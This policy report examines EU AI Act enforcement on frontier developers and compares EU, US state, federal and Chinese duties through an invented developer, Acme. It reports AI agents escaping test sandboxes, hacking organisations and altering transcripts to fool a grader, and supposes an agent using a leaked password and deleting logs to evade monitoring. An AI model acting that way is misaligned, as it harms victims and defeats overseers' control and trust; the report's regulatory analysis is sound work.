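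The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of these risks covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Under Article 55, the risks may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The word "development" supports much of the Commission's claim that it can act on accidents in a laboratory.

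The developer must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Finally, it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Security matters to the other duties because someone who steals the model's weights will not run evaluations or report incidents.

The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how many tests are enough. Legislators left both questions to technical standards, which take years to write, and to the Code of Practice until the standards are ready.

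### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting companies, researchers and civil-society groups. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third concerns only developers of models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risk and defines measurable risk levels in advance, based largely on what a model can do. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, estimates the risk, and compares the result with its levels. It also runs lighter tests at set points during development. Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The office can question the report but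 does not have to approve it.

Under the Code, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or hold the model back. No other European rule comes as close to pacing. A company could comply and still improve its models as fast as it liked, provided that its safeguards kept up, which is also roughly what Amodei wanted in September. The rule's weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable, so a company that tolerates a lot of risk will seldom have to stop.

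The Code requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators, but it allows exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. These evaluators examine a particular model, whereas Amodei's embedded evaluators could also see training runs that never lead to a product.

A company may refuse the Code, but it must still meet the duties in the Act. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission that its own method of complying is adequate, whereas the question for a signatory is whether it kept its commitments. The Commission has said that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because it knows less about how they work. It can also take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets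 a fine.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If the Code does go beyond the Act, signatories have accepted duties that the legislature never imposed. The rule about not proceeding with development, one of the most useful in the Code, may be such a duty.

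### Who does the checking

The AI Office enforces these rules for the Commission. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to run its own evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In extreme cases, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the office's lead scientific adviser. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may prove important because employees are often the only people outside a company's management who know what happens in its laboratory.

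Testing is less developed. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has depended heavily on the companies for access to new models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked. Four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no promise of access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that point, the British AI Security Institute was the only public body that had tested Mythos directly. Anthropic later offered ENISA access, but the American export order contributed to a delay of months before the EU could test the model. An EU official told AFP that the same thing could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

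Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen had promised access would become mandatory in August. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission now has that legal power and is building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on what developers tell it. But a legal right of access is less useful if the American government has forbidden the company to grant it.

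### The requests of August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the last week of August. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

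More than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, had to explain how they complied with copyright law and supply summaries of their training data. They had not published detailed summaries or joined informal talks with the office. The office sent separate requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, covering the subjects outsiders know least about: how the developers protect their models from physical, human and AI-related threats, whether they allow independent evaluation, and how they monitor use after release.

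The office titled its letters "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggested. The letters showed that the office expected companies to have used the year since August 2025 to work out whether their models posed systemic risk, prepare documents, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code or meet the requirements of its three chapters by other means.

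Regnier told AFP in October that the Act was working because it had already forced companies to hand over information, though he would not say what they had disclosed. The Commission has not published the answers, so outsiders cannot judge how good they were. The American reviews have a similar problem, but it is smaller in Europe because the public at least knows that the Commission asked questions and broadly what they were about.

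### Incidents inside the laboratory

The July attack on Hugging Face came about a week before the office gained its new powers. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said both companies had told the Commission privately before going public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test.

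Another OpenAI incident exposed a gap in the reporting duty. In May, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and used RubyGems, a public software package repository. When the incident came to light, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv treats this as a failure to follow the rules, but adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

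The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Unauthorized messages between agents may cause none of these. Yet they are the kind of early warning a regulator would most want, because similar agents attacked a company two months later. Maarten Herbosch concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

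It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the Commission told Tech Policy Press that the duties on systemic risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, objects that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on sale. He says that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

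The two readings are easier to reconcile for a model that eventually goes on sale than for a research model that never leaves the laboratory. The developer of a model that goes on sale has to show that it dealt with the risks of the whole development process, so the European Commission can examine what happened during training. The Commission's *General FAQ* extends the duties to models used internally for work that is essential to a product or service, or that affects the rights of people in the EU, but a company could argue that an experiment meets neither condition.

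Most of the agents in the July attack ran a research model, and a small minority ran GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe at the time, the Commission has a fairly ordinary case over the agents that ran Sol, but a much bolder one over those that ran the research model.

### From questions to a possible investigation

In October the office followed up with requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. It had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Virkkunen announced the step at an AI summit in Dublin. She said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission was ready to do whatever was needed to make companies follow the Act.

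The office wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (4 December) cites people familiar with the matter who say that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

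Bloomberg's sources also say the Commission might get around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. The company would then be at fault for failing to foresee and contain what its agents might do, whatever the model's legal status. This reading fits the word "development" in Article 55 and would be sensible for a law about systemic risk. No court has tested it, and OpenAI or Anthropic would have good reason to challenge it, because the result would decide how much of their research European officials may supervise.

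Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that had joined an appeal for firm enforcement, predicted in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years. The six months end on 2 February 2027, so proceedings opened by January would fall within them, though a decision or a fine would almost certainly come later.

### What became of the September promises

Von der Leyen had promised on 16 September to invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss pacing. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that day, in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, that she gave no date and named no companies. Three weeks later AFP still described the talks as a proposal. By early December there was no public sign that the meeting had taken place.

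EU leaders held their first long discussion of AI at an informal summit in Dublin in November. They heard from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has often warned that AI could escape human control. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that they will return to the subject on 5 February 2027. The Dublin summit was a meeting of governments with one developer of general-purpose models, Mistral, as a guest, not the meeting that von der Leyen described.

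Her promise to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluation and verification is harder to judge, because she attached no project or deadline to it. The EU, Canada and the United Kingdom already belonged to an international network of AI safety institutes founded in 2024, so some cooperation would have continued anyway. In October, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, was still urging the EU to "work more closely with middle powers like Canada", which suggests he had not yet seen much change. It is unclear whether the three have started anything new since then.

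Plans to spread AI through the economy have moved faster. By 3 December von der Leyen's special envoy had given her a plan for industrial AI in six sectors. In a video message that day she called for clear rules and human control, but much of the message was about putting AI to work in every region and industry, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026). The Commission sees no conflict between the two aims. However, the industrial plan requires little from Anthropic or OpenAI, while pacing requires their cooperation and probably Washington's.

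Some members of the European Parliament doubted from the start that Europe could do much about the pace of AI development. Their main argument, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), was that most leading developers are based elsewhere.

### Objections from European companies

Several of Europe's best-known AI companies oppose a slowdown, including Mistral, the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, and Hugging Face, which has French founders and was the victim of the July attack. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, also opposes it.

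A limit on frontier AI would give Mistral time to catch up if it applied only to the leading companies. But companies behind the frontier have a particular reason to be wary, because a limit that also applied to anyone who got close could preserve the current ranking, in which no European company is near the top. Von der Leyen wants to slow frontier development and give Europe more AI capability of its own, but she has not explained which kind of limit would allow both.

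Mistral opposes a slowdown but not the AI Act, and it signed the Code of Practice in July 2025. That same month, Mensch joined the heads of more than 40 European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations, complaining that European rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. Regnier replied that there would be no pause or grace period. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

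The companies disputed the Commission's own argument, saying they found the Act unpredictable. They had a point about high-risk systems, where a firm could spend money preparing for a deadline that legislators then moved. The complaint is weaker for frontier models. The duties on their developers took effect on schedule, apply to a handful of companies with large legal departments, and come with a detailed code that most of those developers helped to shape.

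### Critics who find the Act too weak

Other Europeans think the Commission has too few powers, or too little will to use them. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament warn of "legislative gaps". The EU planned separate rules to make it easier for victims to hold AI companies liable, but shelved them. The four also say that current law does not cover research, testing and development, and that this leaves Europeans unprotected.

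Regnier disagrees. He told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, including through cyberattacks or biological and chemical misuse. He calls the rules "fully fit for purpose". Under this condition, the Act could still miss some accidents, since an agent that escapes in California and damages only an American company might not affect the European market. The condition also explains why the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about victims in the EU.

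Benifei has also said that the AI Office already has the powers it needs to deal with dangerous models on the European market. This is consistent with his other statement, which concerns models still in the laboratory. If the courts uphold the Commission's wider reading, that would resolve much of his second complaint, but the liability rules would still be missing.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that the strongest penalty, ordering a company to withdraw a model, fits this kind of accident. The company can answer that it has fixed the problem or already moved to another model. He would rather the Commission check whether signatories keep their promises under the Code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. The Commission could also specify the precautions it may require, such as keeping a model off the internet until its developer has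 solved the safety problem. That would have been useful before July, when the agents only had to get out of their sandboxes.

Product liability law might help victims, but Gori sees a difficulty there too. Manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. That would be true of any AI agent that escaped, so a court would have to ask what the company had done to prevent the escape.

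### Is the AI Office large enough?

Counts of the office's staff vary. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. AFP reported a total of around 125 in October. Touzet estimated that only about 35 worked on enforcement and said they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

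By any of these figures, the office is small for its workload. It is examining the summer's incidents while checking replies from more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Benifei and Pandit both say it needs more technical experts. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, an increase of about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote that information requests are a necessary first step but cannot enforce the Act on their own. The next steps require political will as well as staff, and the EU official who spoke anonymously to AFP admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. Benifei proposes that Europe build more of its own, including a publicly funded AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the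 European physics centre. That would take years, but the Commission has to decide about OpenAI and Anthropic this winter.

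## What one frontier developer must do under each set of rules

Following a single company through all the rules helps show how much a developer's legal duties differ from one market to another. Trump and von der Leyen disagree sharply about the dangers of frontier AI, but we can't infer the size of the legal differences from that.

Acme is an invented developer that had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and trained its new model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. On Monday 11 January 2027 it launches the model in France, California, New York, Illinois and mainland China, and keeps the weights on its own servers. Ten days later, a customer asks one of Acme's agents to compare shipping prices. The agent finds a leaked password and, without being told to, uses it to break into the network of a logistics company in Lyon. Nobody is hurt, but the repairs cost $4 million. Acme finds out at noon the same day.

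### Whether the rules cover Acme

Three American states have laws on frontier developers, and all three use the same definitions. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer counts as "large", and has many more duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The other two laws are the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the state's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315. Acme exceeds both thresholds, with three times the compute and four times the revenue. The New York law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the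 state, wherever the developer has its headquarters.

In the EU, the AI Act presumes that Acme's model carries systemic risk because its training used 30 times the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Acme will deal with the European Commission rather than national regulators, because only the Commission enforces this part of the Act, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*.

China's rules have no threshold of this kind. They cover Acme because it offers generative AI to the public on the mainland, and they would cover a much smaller company that did the same. No federal AI statute in the United States covers Acme.

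The thresholds matter more for companies smaller than Acme. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside all three state laws but be at five times the European threshold. Under the state laws, a developer with a model like Acme's but only $400 million in revenue would have to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents. But the main civil penalties in those laws apply only to large developers, so the smaller company would face little penalty for failing to comply.

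### What Acme files and publishes before the launch

California requires Acme to publish two documents. One is a frontier AI framework, which describes how Acme manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

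The framework must cover ten subjects, including the levels of ability at which Acme considers a model dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. Acme must also follow the framework it publishes.

The other document is a transparency report, which Acme must publish by the time it launches the model. It lists basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and summarises Acme's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Many developers already publish a "system card" with each model, which is enough if it contains the same information. Every three months, Acme also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. California's rules therefore cover internal use,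 on which the European rules are unclear.

New York requires nearly the same documents, though its framework must describe "in detail" how Acme handles each subject. Acme must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The statement lists the company's name, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts. Acme must also pay a share of the office's costs. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the department has told large developers to register by 1 January 2027, ten days before Acme's launch. Summaries on internal use are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so Acme's first-quarter summary is due by 30 April.

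Illinois requires a similar disclosure statement, filed with the state's emergency management agency along with a fee. Acme needs no framework under Illinois law until 2028. Lawyers disagree about when the transparency report requirement starts. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects most of the law to take effect in 2027 and only the framework and audit provisions in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, puts transparency reporting in 2028 as well. The law's text supports the earlier date, since the legislature attached 2028 to the framework and the audit but not to the report. Acme can avoid the question by using its California report in Illinois too, changing only the summaries, which Illinois requires in a machine-readable format.

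Acme notifies the EU's AI Office and prepares the technical, copyright and training-data documents that the AI Act requires. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it also prepares a safety framework and a risk report. Much of this repeats what Acme does for California, which has a separate law on publishing information about training data.

China's rules cover subjects that none of the three state laws address. The tests that Acme submits to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for its filing are mainly about political and social content. According to The Straits Times, banned content includes material that endangers national security and interests, promotes ethnic discrimination, terrorism, pornography or violence, or is fake and harmful. Acme also needs people's consent before it trains a model on their personal information.

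The federal government offers Acme two steps, and Acme breaks no law if it takes neither. Acme can give officials up to 30 days of early access to the model, and it can adopt the Accord's controls and audits. Crowell & Moring reports that Trump described the federal approach as corporate "self-policing".

### Whether anyone can refuse the launch

No official in Brussels or the three states has to approve Acme's model. New York and Illinois come closest to requiring approval, because they forbid a large developer to deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers who owns and runs the company, and neither law lets officials reject it because the model seems dangerous. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than Acme's revenue for two hours.

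In China, the CAC can hold the launch back. It doesn't normally refuse domestic companies, but Acme would have to start the filing well before January and could not be sure of its launch date.

After the launch, officials elsewhere have more power. The Commission can restrict Acme's model or withdraw it from the European market. The U.S. Commerce Department could use an export-control letter to cut off foreigners' access, as it did with Fable. The state laws give no one the power to withdraw a model.

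### Whom Acme must tell about the break-in

News reports on the state laws tend to compare their deadlines, which are 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But the deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", and Acme's break-in probably isn't one. All three states define such an incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
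- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or is injured.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Nobody accessed Acme's weights and nobody was hurt, which rules out the first and third definitions. The second seems to require catastrophic damage, and $4 million is 0.4% of the $1 billion in the law. The remaining definition, deception, depends on facts that Acme may not know on the first day. An agent that only used a leaked password did not deceive Acme, but if it also deleted log entries to hide the break-in from Acme's monitoring, Acme might have to report the incident.

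OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026, when they altered transcripts to trick an automated grader. The test measured hacking, so the exception for tests of deception might not apply. OpenAI could still have argued that cheating for a better score did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. State officials could therefore miss an early warning, as European officials could under the AI Act.

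Suppose Acme's agent did delete the log entries, and Acme accepts that this made the break-in a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts when Acme knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred. If that is noon on Thursday 21 January, Acme must report by noon on Sunday 24 January. In California, it has until Friday 5 February. In practice, Acme would probably meet the earlier deadline in all three states, since it would have little reason to withhold from California a report it had already written for the other two. If the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, for instance because the agent had entered a hospital's systems, Acme would have 24 hours in all three states to tell the police or another suitable authority.

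All three states must also set up a channel for members of the public to report incidents, which the company in Lyon could use. California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for managing these risks if they warn the state's attorney general about a substantial danger. The public would learn little from incident reports, because the three states exempt them from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries. California's summaries are to begin in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

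Acme is more likely to have to report the break-in to the EU. The AI Act requires a report on a serious incident "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. It is debatable whether $4 million in repairs counts as serious property damage. But Herbosch concluded that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face, although that attack also injured nobody, and the same reasoning would cover Acme. Acme's position is also legally simpler than OpenAI's. Because its model is already on sale and the victim is in France, Acme cannot rely on the research exemption or argue that the incident had no effect in Europe.

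China's generative AI rules mainly address content, so Acme's duties there would depend on general cybersecurity and computer crime law. In November 2026 the planning agency announced that developers would have to disclose incidents, which suggests that officials see a gap. Under US federal law, Acme has no duty as an AI developer to report an incident to anyone.

### Who audits Acme

In January 2027 no law requires Acme to undergo an independent audit of its safety work. Illinois will be the first state to require one, from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York imposes an equivalent duty.

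Acme will have to hire an auditor every year and give it the unredacted versions of its published documents. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and Acme may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. Acme must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether Acme has followed the rules on frameworks and transparency, including its own framework, but does not certify that the model is safe. If Acme had written a weak framework and followed it, it could pass the audit and still release an agent that breaks into networks. The auditor must also describe how it manages conflicts of interest, but the Act sets no limit on its fee, so a contract as large as the one between Anthropic and Accenture would not clearly break the rule.

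In New York, a new state-backed centre at Binghamton University may partly substitute for an outside auditor. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre, which has $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. California has passed laws on a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring, but the laws do not require Acme to hire one.

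Under the EU Code, Acme would bring in outside evaluators for its model unless an exception applied, and the AI Office could run its own evaluation. In China, officials test the model through accounts Acme gives them.

### The largest possible fines

The relevant EU ceiling is in Article 101 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives it as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Acme:

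3% × $2 billion = $60 million

This is much more than €15 million, so the limit is $60 million. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that the 7% rate often quoted in news reports, which would give $140 million, applies to prohibited practices, such as some forms of manipulation. Freshfields point out that the Commission uses the turnover of the whole corporate group, so the limit would rise to $6 billion if Acme belonged to a group with $200 billion in turnover.

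The Commission can fine Acme over its agent's break-in to a network only if it finds that Acme broke the rules intentionally or negligently, for example by failing to assess the risk properly. Other grounds for fines listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include giving misleading answers and refusing the Commission access to the model. Even a minor incident could therefore become expensive if Acme handles the investigation badly.

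California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York originally set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut them to bring the law closer to California's.

Suppose Acme makes a false statement about its risks, skips a quarterly summary and fails to report a critical safety incident, and each state counts three violations. The maximum fines would be $3 million in California and $7 million each in New York and Illinois. The $17 million total is less than a third of the maximum European fine. A $1 million penalty equals about four and a half hours of Acme's revenue, and the maximum European fine equals about 11 days.

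All three states can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, though Illinois cannot until its framework duty begins in 2028. This may be the most useful provision after a break-in that Acme did not have to report. If Acme promised to block its agents from using other people's passwords and then did not, California's attorney general could sue. The rule also gives Acme's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague. New York's requirement to describe matters in detail counters this if DIGIT enforces it.

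### The results side by side

| Jurisdiction | Covered? | Before launch | Can anyone refuse the launch? | Report on the break-in | Audit | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (France) | Yes, 30 times the 10²⁵ threshold | Notification, documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; framework and risk report under the Code | No, but the Commission can withdraw the model later | Probably, to the AI Office without undue delay | No annual audit; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | $60 million |
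| California | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | Framework, transparency report | No | Probably not; if critical, to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Yes, same thresholds | Framework, transparency report, disclosure statement | No, once Acme has filed and paid | Probably not; if critical, to DIGIT within 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
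| Illinois | Yes, same thresholds | Disclosure statement, probably a transparency report; framework from 2028 | No, once Acme has filed and paid | Probably not; if critical, to the emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours | Independent, every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| US federal government | No AI statute applies | Optional early access and Accord | No advance approval; export controls can cut off access | No duty specific to AI | Only under the voluntary Accord | None for skipping voluntary steps |
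| Mainland China | Yes, as a public service of any size | Content tests, filing, security assessment | Yes, the CAC can hold it back | Depends on general cybersecurity law | Officials try the model | Depends on general law; the CAC can also block a service |

### Similar documents and different powers

Acme could meet most of its documentation duties in the three states and under the EU Code with one framework and one detailed model report, each slightly adapted. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) finds that the state laws and parts of the AI Act share core requirements, including risk assessments, transparency reports and incident reporting. On paper, California's rules are therefore closer to the EU's than to White House policy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) goes further, saying that the three states have in effect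 set a national standard because frontier developers will operate in all of them.

The state laws deal only with catastrophes, while the European list of systemic risks also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The larger difference is that when a company's documents are poor, the Commission can act against the model itself, while a state attorney general can sue for a sum that Acme earns in a few hours.

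China differs most in controlling a model's launch and what it may produce, but both China and New York regulate how chatbots treat people. The Straits Times reports that Chinese providers of AI companions must remind users that the bot is not a real person and may not offer minors intimate virtual relationships. New York also requires reminders from companion services, and The Paypers reports that a law there limiting manipulative chatbots for minors takes effect in June 2027.

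China's control over launches would probably not have prevented Acme's accident, because the filing does not test for hacking ability. The American and European documents at least require Acme to consider that danger, although they do not guarantee that Acme will find it.

### What could change the results

Acme's duties in the three states depend on federal action. The president's December 2025 order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act despite it, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. An act of Congress would be a more serious threat to the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

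California and New York can also let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of their own. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole Act, but only if those rules also require independent audits. The Accord is very unlikely to qualify, since it sets no standard for reporting incidents to the authorities. The FRONTIER Act might, because it includes both incident reporting and independent review.

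Nobody knows yet how strictly officials will enforce these rules. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027, and the Commission's powers to fine developers are still untested. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review. But a spokesperson declined to give reporters details of how the state would act against companies that fail to register, The Paypers reports.

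The Chinese row in the table is the least certain. Officials can interpret a term like "harmful information" broadly or narrowly, and the filing could be a formality for one company and a barrier for another. The minister of state security named Anthropic and OpenAI when he warned about foreign AI in September, so officials would probably examine an American frontier model more closely than a domestic one. If Acme is American, its own government could also stop the launch in China with an export-control letter.

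## Would regulation or a slowdown hand the lead to a rival?

Acme spends money and staff time on every set of rules it faces. The Trump administration fears that such burdens, and still more a deliberate slowdown, would cost American companies their lead over China. Its argument has four premises and needs all of them:

1. **The lead is decisive.** The country with the most capable AI gains a large and lasting advantage in security and wealth.
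2. **The lead is small enough to lose.** If it were ten years, a few months of delay would hardly matter.
3. **Rules slow the side that adopts them,** by enough to use up much of the lead.
4. **The rival would not slow down too.**

| Premise | Trump administration | Chinese government | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead is decisive | Accepts it | Rejects the idea of a race, but resists dependence on American technology | Accepts it in part, and wants more AI capability of its own for security |
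| The lead is small enough to lose | Usually accepts it | Complains of an American monopoly | Has not made this part of its case |
| Rules slow the side that adopts them | Accepts it | Rejects it for its own rules | Rejects it, and argues that clear law helps innovation |
| The rival would not slow down | Accepts it | Has itself rejected a slowdown | Hopes that companies will pace themselves together |

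American officials contradict each other on the size of the US lead. In July 2026, Sacks cited the latest Chinese model as a reason for the United States to avoid excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes Bessent, the treasury secretary, as saying of the Chinese on 8 September that "they can never get ahead of us". If Bessent is right, no safety rule could give China the lead.

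Xi has said that AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" and not one country's solo performance. Lizzi Lee told KPBS that each government wants to prevent the other from establishing a "tech chokepoint" over it. Chinese leaders could therefore oppose a freeze that would leave them behind even if they don't believe the AI race has a finish line.

### How much a lead is worth

A lead of a few months seems to matter a good deal in hacking. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, on ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that this benchmark measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged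 76.2% on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, while Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models could do rather than what ordinary users could get from them.

A government with the better model can fix or exploit such flaws before an opponent finds them, but only until the opponent's model catches up. In a second test, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got roughly halfway on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts.

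The commercial value of the lead is harder to judge. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of them. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The figures are about a year apart, but they suggest that many customers accept a slightly weaker model while others pay a lot for the best.

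The lead would be decisive in Trump's sense only if it lasted or grew. Recursive self-improvement could make it grow if the leader's AI speeds up research more than the follower's does. In that case, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen as American laboratories automate more of their work. If the gap stays about the same through 2027, the lead is probably worth less than Trump thinks.

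### The gap between released models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high on the Progress Index, a scale the testing company Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, compared with 368 for the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

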